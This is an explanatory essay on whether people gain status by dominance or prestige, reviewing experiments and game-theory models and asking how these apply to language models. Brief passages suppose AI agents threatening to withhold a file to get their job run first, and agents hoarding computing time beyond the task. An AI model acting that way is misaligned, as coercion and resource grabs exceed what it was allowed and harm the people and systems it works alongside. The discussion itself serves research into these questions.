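# Do models trained on human data seek status through dominance or through prestige?

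## Status, dominance and prestige: the basic concepts

Social rank, or status, is how much influence, attention and deference a person gets relative to others in a group. Psychologists and anthropologists distinguish two main ways of gaining it. Dominance is rank gained by threatening or harming others, so that they comply out of fear. Prestige is rank that others freely grant to someone whose skill, knowledge or help they value. The distinction is also relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from human writing in which people pursue rank in both ways.

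Suppose two AI agents share one server, and each wants its own job to run first. Agent A threatens to withhold a data file that B needs unless B waits. Agent B, whose past forecasts have been good, predicts that both jobs will finish sooner if B's goes first. A wins by dominance if B gives in to the threat, and B wins by prestige if A gives way because it trusts B's judgement. We could not tell from a log of whose job ran first which route the winner took, or whether either agent cared about rank.

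*Two Ways to the Top*, by Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, illustrates dominance with Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford Motor Company from 1945 to 1980. He humiliated and punished employees at will, and reminded those who contradicted him that his name was on the building. Their example of prestige is the investor Warren Buffett. Business leaders travel to Nebraska for his advice, and he has a reputation for steering decisions without controlling them. People can also have rank without running a company. Among Kalahari foragers, who have little wealth and few offices, a skilled hunter or a good arguer speaks more in discussions, and the others give his opinion a bit more weight.

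Deference means yielding to another party's wishes or judgement because of its rank. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) calls deference coerced when people defer to avoid harm and voluntary when they defer out of admiration. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) quotes an old description of the Andaman Islands that includes a clear case of voluntary deference: young men attached themselves to a skilled and good-tempered hunter, brought him presents and helped him cut his canoes.

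Power is control over resources or outcomes that others care about, with or without their respect. A new manager who sets the work rota has power on the first morning, before anyone on the staff fears or admires them. Cheng and colleagues treat power as something a person either has or lacks, whereas dominance and prestige are strategies for gaining rank that people without a formal position can also use. One person can use both, so they are not types of person. A teacher who controls rewards and punishments may frighten some pupils and win the respect of others. When researchers had people rate themselves and their peers on dominance and prestige, the two scores were almost unrelated.

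### How one theory joined two accounts of rank

Cheng and colleagues describe two older, contradictory accounts of how people gain rank. In the competence-based account, a group grants influence to the members it believes are most able and committed, and bullying does not raise anyone's rank. Experiments support this account by showing that people gain influence when they make good comments, seem expert or contribute generously to a common fund. In the conflict-based account, people gain rank by threatening or attacking others until they submit. Its supporters can cite studies in which toughness and coercion are associated with influence and control of resources, and a survey in which about 48% of men and 45% of women gave status or reputation as the main reason for their last act of aggression. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers people's reasons for attacking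 and not whether attacking raised their rank.

Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue in *The evolution of prestige* that humans inherited dominance from earlier primates and later acquired a second kind of status, prestige, which grew out of learning from others. Henrich and his later co-authors set out the argument in three steps. First, once our ancestors could pick up detailed techniques by watching, natural selection favoured people who could judge which teachers were best to learn from. Second, the best teachers had more would-be pupils than they could take on, so pupils competed for a place near them by offering help, praise, gifts and deference in conversation. Third, other people could see who received this treatment, so a newcomer who could not yet tell a good hunter from a lucky one could copy the person others followed.

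This kind of copying is indiscriminate. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl watching the best hunter in her community. He leaves early, eats a lot of carrots and puts a third feather on his arrows. She can't tell which habit makes him successful, so she copies most of them. This also helps explain why prestigious people influence opinion on subjects they know little about.

*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured people's tendency to follow whomever others follow. The experiment sorted 800 online participants into groups of ten and asked them whether a screen showed more blue or yellow dots. After ten trials alone, participants made 40 more judgements, each time also choosing a group member to copy. They could see each member's prestige, measured by how often others had copied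 that member, and each member's accuracy over the last one, three, five or ten trials. Participants gave prestige more than three times the weight of accuracy when they saw accuracy for only one trial, but 0.4 times the weight when they saw it for ten.

Small leads in prestige also grew into large ones. In the researchers' model, people gain prestige as others copy them, and a person with prestige *P* attracts new followers in proportion to (1 + *P*)<sup>*s*</sup>, where *s* is the sensitivity of the people choosing. The experiment's estimate of *s* was 2.76, so doubling 1 + *P* makes the attraction almost seven times as strong. Influence within the groups became very unequal without any threats, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.47, where 0 is perfect equality.

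Field evidence that prestige tracks real skill is more mixed. Jiménez and Mesoudi review a study of Hadza hunters in Tanzania, whose reputations predicted their aim, their strength with a bow and their knowledge of animal calls, but not their eyesight. Among Tsimane men in Bolivia, knowledge of medicinal plants was not significantly related to prestige. But that study asked villagers to name important men, and they mostly named holders of formal posts, so it confused prestige with power. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports both kinds of hierarchy in real groups, but no link between either kind and knowledge of the task. Chellappoo (2021) argues that people in two other studies may just have been reasoning about how to reach their goals, although others cite those studies as evidence of a built-in bias toward copying the prestigious.

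Some researchers also dispute the dominance half of the theory, arguing that coercion plays little or no part in human status because people can gang up on a bully. Joint action by lower-ranking members to limit or punish those who dominate is called leveling. Among hunter-gatherers it ranges from criticism and ridicule to ostracism and, at the extreme, execution. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich accept that leveling restrains dominance but conclude from studies of children and adults that dominance still affects who has influence. They also warn that prestige can lead to dominance, because a leader who attracts loyal followers by skill can use them to threaten outsiders.

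### Three other uses of the word

Psychologists often map social behavior on the interpersonal circumplex, a circle with two perpendicular axes. One axis runs from coldness to warmth, meaning friendly, empathetic behavior toward a partner. The other is commonly called "dominance", but *Distant and Distressed*, a study of anxiety and depression, describes it as a tendency toward "dominance or assertion" as opposed to passivity or submission. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, a study of language on Facebook, calls it assertiveness, which is the better name. Assertiveness means pressing one's own position, which doesn't require frightening anyone. A tour guide who cheerfully tells everyone where to stand is both warm and assertive. Warmth is related to prestige but separate from it, since a cold expert can have plenty of prestige.

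The human evidence on both sides is harder to interpret because studies have confused assertiveness with dominance. A meta-analysis that seems to favour the conflict-based account found that "dominance" predicted who looked like a leader better than intelligence did, but it counted both assertive behaviour and aggression as dominance. Some experiments that seem to refute the account used actors with a domineering manner who could not harm the participants, in some cases because they appeared only on video. Cheng and colleagues count these as failed attempts at dominance, which they measure by asking group members whom they fear.

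Social dominance orientation is an attitude of support for inequality between groups. Questionnaires measure it by asking how far people agree that some groups belong above others. The score does not measure how someone behaves toward a colleague, so a timid person who has never threatened anyone can score high.

In game theory, a dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do. This sense of "dominant" has nothing to do with fear. The Hawk-Dove game, which theorists use to explain dominance among animals, usually has no dominant strategy. Two rivals for a resource each choose to fight (Hawk) or to share (Dove). Suppose the resource is worth 4 points and losing a fight takes away 6. Two evenly matched Hawks can each expect −1, and two Doves get 2 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Dove yields and the Hawk gets all 4. Each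 rival therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. Zeng and colleagues explain that rivals can avoid fighting if a visible difference, such as size, the result of an earlier contest, or who arrived first, settles who yields. This produces stable dominance hierarchies.

### Leading and following

Steven Byrnes, in *Social status part 1/2* (2024), who works on AI safety, starts from something much smaller than a fight: everyday differences over where to eat or whose turn it is to talk. If Alice's preferences predict what happens better than Beth's do, Alice is "mostly leading" and Beth is "mostly following". Byrnes models a joint decision as a weighted average. If Alice's share of the lead is *w*, the pair choose the option with the highest value of

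*w* × (its value to Alice) + (1 − *w*) × (its value to Beth).

In Byrnes's worked example, the two are ordering food for a meeting.

| | Pizza | Sushi | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice | 3 | 4 | Sushi |
| Value to Beth | 5 | 2 | Pizza |
| As equals (*w* = 0.5) | 4 | 3 | Pizza |
| With Alice as boss (*w* = 0.9) | 3.2 | 3.8 | Sushi |

Beth cares more about the choice, so she gets her pizza if she and Alice are equals. If Alice is the boss, her mild preference wins. Their shares of the say have to add up to 100%, and friction starts when the shares they expect add up to more. If a boss expects 90% of the say and an intern expects 20%, the boss will find the intern presumptuous, even though the intern is far from trying to take over.

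In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes defines status as a tacit shared understanding of how much someone can lead without pushback. Dominance and prestige are two reasons to follow. In his example of dominance, Alice and Beth both want to lead, and Beth gives way because she is afraid of offending Alice. In his example of prestige, Beth admires Alice and wants her to lead. Byrnes regards these as two caricatures among many possibilities. Beth might also follow to escape blame if the plan fails, or to flatter a boss she neither fears nor admires. Or Alice might be a guide in a dangerous country who knows whether the river has piranhas. Henrich and Gil-White's theory would probably put the guide under prestige, but Byrnes separates trust in someone's information from admiration. This distinction is useful for studying language models, because a model that accepts an expert's answer may only be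 treating expertise as evidence that the answer is correct.

Byrnes writes about people, but the arithmetic can also apply to two programs exchanging text. It requires only two parties with different preferences and some record of what they ended up doing. One program can use dominance if it can make things worse for the other, for example by withholding a file.

### Three claims about language models

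Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers use examples, ratings or rewards to shape the model's behavior, usually into that of a helpful assistant. The assistant is a persona, a character that the model plays, and a prompt can make the model play others, such as a ruthless negotiator. A model becomes an agent when developers set it up to act over many steps, often with tools or alongside other agents.

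People who write about status in such systems may be making any of three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

- The model shows a behaviour. Its output contains threats, for example, or displays of expertise. This much is easy to produce on demand: *PsychAdapter* describes a system that takes numerical settings for personality traits and writes text from a chosen region of the circumplex, "Cold-Hearted" among them.
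- The model adapts the behaviour to the situation as people do. The participants in the dot experiment leaned on prestige when they had little direct evidence of skill and much less when they had plenty. A model that merely favoured popular sources everywhere would match them in the first condition and fail in the last.
- The model has a status motive, a lasting tendency to pursue rank for its own sake, even when rank does not help the task. In people, Byrnes suspects an innate drive to feel admired and another to feel feared, each much stronger in some individuals than in others.

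Behaviour in a single situation cannot establish the third claim, as one of Byrnes's examples shows. Bud, a bully, has demanded Ned's lunch money every day for a month, and today Ned refuses. Ned may be unusually hungry, or he may have finally decided to stand up for himself, but he would say the same words in either case. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to see how he responds to something unrelated to lunch, such as Bud mocking his freckles.

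Rank-seeking in a model is ambiguous in the same way. High rank helps an agent get other things it wants, so seeking rank when it helps finish a task is not evidence of a status motive. Tests are informative only when rank is useless to the task or interferes with it. Power-seeking, which means acquiring control or resources beyond what the assigned task needs or permits, does not establish a status motive either. An agent might hoard computing time purely as insurance against failure, with no tendency to pursue rank.

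## How people gain rank by fear or by respect, and how observers tell the two apart

Dominance and prestige can both lead one person to give way to another, so an observer has to look at how that came about. Cheng and colleagues describe each strategy as a sequence. A dominant person takes things away from others or threatens to, often unpredictably, and the others become afraid. They comply to protect something they value more than the point in dispute, such as their safety or livelihood, though the dominant person has given them no reason to agree.

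A prestigious person shows skill or knowledge that others would like to have. The others respect and admire the person, seek their advice, copy what they do, and shift their own opinions toward the person's. They also go along with some wishes they disagree with, because they want to stay in favour with someone they can learn from.

Two trainee cooks might both salt the soup the way the head chef likes it. One does it because the chef shouted at the last cook who didn't, and the other because the chef, in the trainee's opinion, has the better palate. Their soup tastes the same, but at home the frightened trainee will probably go back to old habits, while the admiring one keeps salting it the chef's way.

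According to *Rebels with a cause*, a paper on how breaking rules affects influence, intimidated people typically submit passively and are less inclined to choose the intimidating person as a leader. In *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, Cheng also considers rank gained by intimidation less stable.

### Signs in posture, speech and conduct

The pride expression is a visible sign of prestige, and *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (Tracy and Witkower, 2026) reviews about two decades of research on it. A proud person stands upright with an expanded chest, tilts the head up by about 20 degrees, smiles slightly, and puts hands on hips or raises both fists. Educated North Americans recognise the expression 80 to 90% of the time. At the 2004 Olympics, judo fighters from 36 countries were more likely to show it after winning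 than after losing. Paralympic fighters blind from birth also showed several parts of it, though they could not have learned it by watching others.

Onlookers treat pride as a sign that someone knows the answer. In experiments that Tracy and Witkower describe, participants could earn money on difficult trivia questions and could copy a group member who was secretly working with the researchers. They copied this person much more often when the person looked proud than when the person looked neutral, ashamed or happy. Someone who looks proud can therefore gain some of the benefits of prestige without being skilled.

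People display dominance differently from prestige, by tilting the head down, keeping a neutral face and holding an open, expansive posture. Smiling makes them look considerably less dominant. Both displays make the body look larger, but in groups working on a task, the prestigious members pushed out their chests slightly while the dominant ones spread their arms and took up more space. The Mayangna, a small-scale society in Nicaragua with little exposure to Western media, could tell the two displays apart.

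Observers also envy people who show pride, like them less and often find them arrogant, especially when they see no achievement to justify the pride. Successful people therefore often hide their pride, so a modest manner doesn't prove that someone has low prestige. Chinese and American gold medallists showed about the same amount of pride after beating foreigners, but the Chinese athletes showed less than the Americans after beating compatriots.

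*People are less likely to selfishly deceive those who achieved status* (Boukarras, Placidi and colleagues, 2025) contains profiles, written for an experiment on lying, that are useful for identifying signs in speech. The dominant colleague always takes the floor, interrupts, criticises others and tries to impose decisions. The competent colleague understands the topic, works fast and proposes the right solutions. The table below combines these profiles, and participants' reactions to them, with Tracy and Witkower's findings on posture. The last three rows come from Cheng and colleagues.

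| Marker | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Interrupts, criticises, tries to impose decisions | Explains, solves problems, proposes what works |
| Posture and face | Head down, neutral face, arms spread wide | Head up, slight smile, chest out (the pride display) |
| Emotion in others | Fear, anger and disgust | Admiration and respect, sometimes envy |
| Personality | Aggressive, narcissistic, manipulative | Agreeable, conscientious, high self-esteem |
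| Treatment of subordinates | Punishes erratically, takes more than others from shared resources | Lets others copy and learn, makes sacrifices for the group |
| Feared or liked | Feared, and often disliked | Liked, and not feared |

Speech is an ambiguous sign of whether someone gains rank by fear or by respect. A surgeon who interrupts a colleague to prevent a mistake is assertive, but may be relying on expertise rather than fear. Zeng and colleagues point out that observers sometimes mistake signs of dominance for prestige, and that traits that make a person intimidating can also make that person useful to others. This matters for language models because a text exchange has no posture or facial expressions, so an observer must judge from words and conduct alone whether one party threatened the other with a loss.

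### The Lost on the Moon experiment

Intimidation works among small children. Cheng and colleagues cite research on three- to six-year-olds in which grabbing a toy, insulting another child or hitting was as likely to secure a toy as making suggestions and offering help. In other studies, threats, physical fitness and similar characteristics were the strongest predictors of influence at ages 9 to 13, but were unrelated to it at 14 to 17. Some researchers have argued that adults, unlike children, do not tolerate coercion.

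Cheng and colleagues tested whether it still works among adults by bringing together 191 students at the University of British Columbia in 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student first worked alone on an exercise called Lost on the Moon, ranking 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on one ranking, and every member would get a $5 bonus if it scored well. Two cameras recorded the discussions.

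Afterwards the students privately rated every other member of their group from 1 to 7 on eight items measuring dominance and eight measuring prestige. The dominance scale includes "I am afraid of him/her" and statements that the person enjoys control or will use aggressive tactics. On the prestige scale, students rated, for example, whether they respected and admired the person and whether the group recognised the person's talents. The researchers corrected for raters who gave everyone high or low marks, then averaged the ratings each student received.

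They asked about fear because a domineering manner is only an attempt at dominance. If the group ignores a man who talks over everyone, he has not gained rank by fear, and counting his manner as dominance would make dominance look ineffective. They objected to the earlier experiments for this reason, since the actors in them posed no threat. They also did not want to rely on opinions about which tactics work. Married people rate an accommodating communication style as a good way to get influence, yet those who use it have less say in the couple's decisions.

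The researchers measured influence in three ways. Group members rated who had received attention, had high status and led the task. Two research assistants who did not know the hypotheses watched the recordings and gave their own ratings. The third measure was behavioural, and compared each student's private ranking with the group's final one:

influence score = −( |*x*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>1</sub>| + |*x*<sub>2</sub> − *g*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*x*<sub>15</sub> − *g*<sub>15</sub>| )

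Here *x*<sub>1</sub> is the rank the student privately gave to item 1, *g*<sub>1</sub> is the rank the group gave it, and so on. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. A perfect match scores 0, and every other score is negative. In a made-up case with three items, Ana ends up closer to the group's decision than Ben does:

| Item | Group's rank | Ana's private rank | Ben's private rank |
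|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Water | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Map | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Influence score | | −(0 + 1 + 1) = −2 | −(2 + 0 + 2) = −4 |

The average student in the real experiment scored about −38, or roughly two and a half places away from the group on each item. The score is a rough measure of influence because Ana might have persuaded the others or agreed with them from the start.

Dominance and prestige each correlated with greater influence on all three measures. The correlations below can range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

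| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by group members | .68 | .57 |
| Influence, rated by outside observers | .57 | .38 |
| Behavioural influence score | .17 | .17 |
| Liking, rated by group members | −.06 | .73 |
| Liking, rated by outside observers | −.18 | .38 |

Scores for dominance and prestige were unrelated (.01). Both still predicted influence after the researchers adjusted for how much group members liked each person. Dominant members were on average neither popular nor unpopular in their own groups, though outside observers thought them less likable.

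The large correlations are with impressions of who was influential. The correlations with behaviour are much smaller. A correlation of .17 means that dominance accounts for about 3% of the differences in how close people were to the group's answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people resist overturning a decision they have already made in private, which would make anyone's influence harder to detect. The ratings also came after the discussion, so some students may have judged someone impressive or frightening because that person had prevailed. The researchers observed the strategies without assigning them, so they could not establish that either one caused anyone's rank.

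It is also unclear how frightened anyone was. The average dominance score was 2.3 out of 7, and a student could score higher by seeming to enjoy control, without scaring anybody. The outside observers judged dominance by how "bossy and pushy" a person seemed, which is closer to assertiveness than to causing fear, and their judgements were not reliably correlated with the behavioural score. The experiment is good evidence that forceful people gain influence, as respected people do, but weaker evidence that they gain it through fear.

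In a second study, 59 other students wore eye trackers while they watched six 20-second clips of three people from one of the groups. They looked at a person for 1.6 more seconds, out of 120, for each extra point of perceived dominance and 1.9 more for each extra point of prestige, after adjusting for how long the person spoke and whether they sat in the middle. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people watch a dominant person in case they attack and a prestigious one to learn from them. If so, attention is a sign of someone's rank but not of how they gained it.

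The viewers' ratings, however, distinguished dominance from prestige. After watching two minutes of video, viewers rated the 12 people in the clips, and their ratings correlated with those of the original group members at .79 for dominance and .66 for prestige. The researchers had picked clips of people who differed widely on both scales, so viewers would probably do less well with an ordinary group.

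### Groups whose members know each other

Students who meet for one experiment have no shared history and little to lose by annoying each other. For *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Brand and Mesoudi instead recruited 30 existing groups of five in Cornwall, including sports clubs, bands, businesses and chess clubs. Members answered 40 quiz questions, such as how much a camel weighs, first alone and then together. Each member then voted in secret for a teammate to answer bonus questions. The best-scoring group won £500.

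As in the student experiment, influential members got higher ratings for both dominance and prestige. But neither rating was related to how much a member knew or predicted the vote. People tended to choose the teammate with the highest individual score, even though nobody had seen the scores, so they could evidently recognise knowledge in people who had no special prestige.

This is a problem for the idea that prestige marks the person most worth following on a given task. It is less of a problem for the idea that prestige comes from skill, since a chess club's best player has earned respect at chess but may know nothing about an unrelated subject. Members whom others wanted to learn from had more prestige but not more dominance. Captains and administrators scored higher on both, which suggests that a formal post brings some of each.

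*Personality predictors of social status attainment* (Grosz, Leckelt and Back, 2020) reports that narcissistic people tend to gain status when a group first meets but lose that advantage after several meetings, a decline that a single short experiment would miss.

The broadest evidence comes from *A meta-analytic review of the associations of personality, intelligence, and physical size* (Grosz, van Aert and Back, 2024), which combined more than 100 years of research on status in face-to-face groups, with 1,064 results from 276 samples and 56,153 participants. Grosz and colleagues considered four paths to status: dominance, competence, virtue and micropolitics. Micropolitics means making oneself look more competent or virtuous by being assertive and outgoing and by adjusting one's behaviour to the impression it makes (self-monitoring). The results largely fitted the micropolitics path, tentatively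 supported competence and virtue, and only partly supported dominance.

The micropolitics path may explain why forceful people so often seem influential. Someone who speaks first and sounds certain can rise without frightening anyone, because others take confidence as a sign of ability. That would be prestige, though perhaps undeserved. But the review cannot rule out rank gained by fear. It related status to traits and body size, not to whether anyone was afraid. Its measures of status also included popularity and admiring respect, which a feared person may lack while still getting their way. Comparisons between the measures were inconclusive.

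### Whether harming others adds anything to helping them

In *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) argue that people grant status to those who benefit them. They argue that being able to harm others helps someone gain status mainly when it also serves the group, as when a strong leader can punish shirkers. They reject the view that dominance is a separate route to lasting status.

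They tested this with two sets of ratings. In 14 countries, 2,751 people, most of them students, judged how far each of 240 behaviours, traits and events, such as being physically strong, doing charity work or being nasty to others, would raise or lower someone's "status and reputation" among peers. Then 425 Americans judged what each item revealed about a person's ability or willingness to benefit or harm others.

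Each of the four qualities, taken alone, went with higher status. The researchers then put all four into one statistical model to estimate what each adds when the others stay the same. In that model, an item one standard deviation higher on ability or willingness to benefit others was 0.28 to 0.60 standard deviations higher in status. Ability to impose costs added only 0.11 for men and no reliable amount for women, and willingness to impose costs added no reliable amount for either.

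In *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2020) reply that the four ratings overlap too much for the model to separate them, a problem called multicollinearity. If the tallest pupils in a school are nearly always the oldest, race results cannot show whether height or age makes pupils fast. They also criticise how Durkee's team measured status. A survey about reputation does seem a poor way to detect rank gained by fear. A shopkeeper who pays a man protection money every week may still say that extortion ruins a man's reputation.

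Durkee and colleagues fairly object that one item on the dominance scale, which says that a person tries to control others, could describe a good organiser as well as a bully. They also cite research that followed new groups over time and found that the early effect of dominance on status shrank while that of prestige lasted. Tracy and Witkower counter that dominance and prestige both predict rank in every study that has measured both and accounted for their overlap. Tracy co-wrote both the student experiment and the reply to Durkee, so she is not a neutral judge.

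The disagreement is partly about what counts as status. If status means esteem, Durkee's evidence is more relevant, and benefits matter far more than threats. But status could also mean getting one's way, which the survey did not measure and which a threat can achieve without earning any esteem.

### Virtue as a third route

Some researchers divide freely granted status into two kinds, one for competence and one for virtue. Boukarras and colleagues wrote profiles in which a virtuous colleague takes on the heavier tasks, gives up time to help and tries to settle conflicts. Prestige as defined earlier includes rank granted for valued help, so status granted for virtue can count as prestige. Their experiment tested whether people treat virtuous and competent colleagues differently.

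Each of 151 participants read about people who had reached high, middle or low status by one route. They then played 48 rounds of an online card game against opponents matching those descriptions. The opponents were in fact fictitious. In each round, the opponent picked one of two face-down cards, but only the participant saw whether the card won. The participant could report the result truthfully or lie to take the win.

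Participants lied for their own gain less often to virtuous high-status opponents than to dominant or competent ones. They lied about equally often to dominant and competent opponents, even though they reported as much respect and admiration for the competent opponents as for the virtuous ones. Boukarras and colleagues suggest that participants could neither learn nor profit from the competent opponents' skills. That would fit the theory that prestige depends on what others hope to gain from a person.

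Anger toward an opponent predicted more lies, but fear did not. An online opponent could not harm participants, so the experiment shows how people treat someone with a record of bullying when they are safe from that person. Participants also rated the three routes as equally effective for gaining status, but this finding means little because every high-status profile described someone whom others always listened to.

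### Inequality without threats

Respect spreads influence unevenly. Morgan and colleagues, who found strong inequality without coercion in their dot experiment, also simulated a population of 400 in which each member either invents a belief or copies someone else's. Being copied adds to a member's prestige, which fades over time. When members can follow anyone, regardless of distance, influence stays fairly equal if sensitivity to prestige, *s*, is below about 1.25. At 1.5 and above, the whole population ends up following one member. For human participants, *s* was 2.76.

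Real groups were less extreme than the simulated ones because participants also paid attention to accuracy. But better information about accuracy did not make influence more equal. The Gini coefficient was 0.51 whether participants saw each member's accuracy on one trial or on ten. With good information, they converged on the most accurate person.

Prestige was a better sign of skill when there was more information. With ten trials of information, more prestigious members had clearly been more accurate. With one trial, the relation was weak and uncertain, yet participants relied on prestige most. In a further simulation, natural selection over 5,000 generations favoured a sensitivity close to the one in the experiment, so following the crowd may be beneficial on average, though it can still give great influence to someone who is no better than the rest.

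### The penalty for wanting status

People who want prestige have a reason to hide that they want it. Anthropologists have reported that the Navajo and the Zuni kept people out of positions of authority if they seemed too eager for them. *Be careful what you wish for* (Choi and Anderson, 2024) tested the same idea in five studies with 1,811 participants. In two of the studies, employees rated their coworkers and reported slightly less respect and admiration for those who seemed to want status more.

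The other three were experiments. In one, 606 people read about a hard-working, pleasant colleague named Kevin or Katherine. Some read that the colleague worked hard to win others' esteem, some read that the motive was achievement, and the rest read nothing about motives. On a 7-point scale of respect and admiration, the status-seeker scored 4.8, compared with 5.9 in each of the other two conditions. The difference came from the motive, since the described work habits were the same.

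The main reason was that status-seekers seemed selfish. In another experiment, a new employee who wanted status for personal gain scored 4.0, one who wanted it to help the team scored 4.7, and one with no stated motive scored 5.4, so a good purpose reduced the penalty but didn't remove it. The final experiment replaced the story with a personality report. When readers knew nothing about how Kevin treated others, he scored 1.1 points lower if the report gave him a very strong desire for status than if it gave him a very weak one. The gap was only 0.4 points when the report also called him very team-oriented.

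Earlier research that Choi and Anderson cite found that people try to conceal their desire for status. Someone who helps everyone and never mentions rank may therefore want it badly. All five studies measured respect and admiration, so they tested a drawback of seeking prestige. Someone who rules by fear might admit to wanting control and lose nothing, as long as others stay afraid.

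## What pushes people toward dominance or prestige

Ruling by fear works only while others would rather yield than fight back. The Hawk-Dove game, in which two rivals for a resource each choose to fight (Hawk) or share (Dove), can show when people will risk a fight. Let *V* be the value of the prize and *C* the cost of losing a fight. If the rivals are evenly matched, a player's average payoffs are:

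| | Rival plays Hawk | Rival plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| Player chooses Dove | 0 | *V*/2 |

Now suppose that people from a large population meet in random pairs, and that a share *p* of them play Hawk. On average, the two strategies earn:

Hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

Dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

Hawks do well when they are rare because they nearly always meet Doves, so more people play Hawk. As Hawks become common, they meet each other more often and lose more fights, so their numbers fall. The mix is stable where both strategies earn the same, which happens at *p* = *V*/*C* if *V* is less than *C*. If the value of the prize exceeds the harm from losing a fight, Hawk always earns more and everyone ends up playing it.

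Here are the results for a prize worth 4, with two different costs of losing:

| | *C* = 10 | *C* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable share of Hawks | 40% | 20% |
| Hawk earns | 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 4 = 1.6 |
| Dove earns | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Meetings that end in a fight | 16% | 4% |

In the Hawk-Dove game, doubling the penalty for losing a fight halves the share of Hawks. Everyone also earns more, because fights become much rarer. A bigger prize increases the share of Hawks. If the prize is worth 8 and the penalty is 10, 80% of people play Hawk.

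The harm from losing a fight doesn't deter everyone equally, though. Suppose Ada would win nine out of ten fights against Bo, the prize is worth 4 points and the loser forfeits 10. By fighting, Ada can expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, while Bo can expect −8.6. Bo does better to give way and get nothing, so Ada takes the prize without a fight. Even if the loser forfeited 20, Ada would still expect to gain 1.6 by fighting. Greater harm from losing discourages evenly matched rivals from trying to dominate each other, but it may do little to protect someone who is much weaker.

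Nobody in the Hawk-Dove game can gain rank by being useful, and a Dove who shares or gives way earns no respect. The game therefore helps explain when dominance is beneficial, but not when people turn to prestige.

### Contested resources and zero-sum beliefs

Food, money and land suit dominance because one person can seize them, and the others lose whatever that person takes. Knowledge, by contrast, is what Zeng and colleagues call a non-rival good, since a hunter who teaches someone to track can still track. They describe research among the Tsimane in which physically formidable men were more likely to get their way in disputes but did not get more respect.

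People can also see a contest where there isn't one. Davidai and Tepper (2023), in *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, define zero-sum beliefs as the conviction that one party's gains must come at others' expense, however resources are actually distributed. Threats and scarcity, even imagined scarcity, encourage these beliefs. *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* measures them with statements such as "The successes of some people are usually the failures of others".

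In *Is Status a Zero-Sum Game?*, Patricia Andrews-Fearon and Shai Davidai (2023) found across ten studies with 3,372 participants that believing status is zero-sum increased people's preference for dominance but not for prestige. This makes sense if people who hold that belief think they can rise only by pushing someone else down. Respect doesn't have to be zero-sum, because the staff of a hospital ward can admire three surgeons at once.

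Inequality may encourage the same way of thinking. In another ten studies, with 3,628 participants, *Economic Inequality Fosters the Belief That Success Is Zero-Sum* (Davidai, 2023) found that people who perceived more economic inequality were more likely to believe that one person's economic success comes at others' expense. These studies are about money and the earlier ones are about status, so it is still a guess that the findings are linked and that inequality makes people domineering.

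Zero-sum thinking can also hurt the people who do it. Gates Cambridge's *What does it mean to see the world as a zero-sum competition?* describes later research led by Andrews-Fearon, with more than 10,000 participants in six countries. In that research, zero-sum thinking helps explain why people fail to cooperate even when they would benefit.

### Outside options and leverage

How much a dominant person can take depends on what the others could get by leaving. Suppose two people hunt together and bring home 10 kilos of meat. Alone, the stronger would get 4 and the weaker 2. The stronger can bully the weaker into accepting a small share, but the weaker does better alone if that share is below 2 kilos, so the bully can keep at most 8. If another band would give the weaker hunter 5 kilos, the bully can keep at most 5.

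In this example the stronger hunter also needs the weaker one, which gives the weaker one a kind of influence biologists call leverage. Subordinates can punish a dominant individual by withholding help or threatening to. Zeng and colleagues explain that leverage exists only where nobody can force the subordinate to help. A guard can make a prisoner dig a ditch, but it is much harder to make someone keep a careful lookout for leopards. Where leverage is common, hierarchies have less one-sided aggression, more reconciliation and smaller differences between ranks.

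Human customs have improved people's outside options by giving them ties to other groups they could go to. Among hunter-gatherers, marriage rules encouraged people to find partners in other groups, gift exchange gave them friends there, and shared rituals brought the groups together regularly.

Zeng and colleagues point out that a person may also help others partly to gain leverage, since the help makes a later threat to stop more effective. A supplier who offers generous terms until a factory depends on the deliveries, and then threatens to cut them off, has moved from useful service to dominance. An observer who saw only the generous phase would probably miss the leverage the supplier was gaining.

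### Norms and leveling

Besides leaving, people can join forces against a bully. This is called leveling, and it in effect raises *C* in the Hawk-Dove game. According to Zeng and colleagues, leveling coalitions are more likely to evolve when dominance brings small gains, when joining takes little effort or risk, and when the members' combined strength exceeds the sum of their individual strengths. Language and projectile weapons made joining easier and safer, because people could plan an ambush together and kill a strong man from a distance with poisoned arrows.

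Groups use norms to decide what to punish. Hunter-gatherers watch for early signs of domineering behaviour, such as giving orders or taking too much when sharing food. They also remind skilled and prestigious people of these norms. These reminders may have pushed good hunters to be generous and kept their prestige from turning into control over others.

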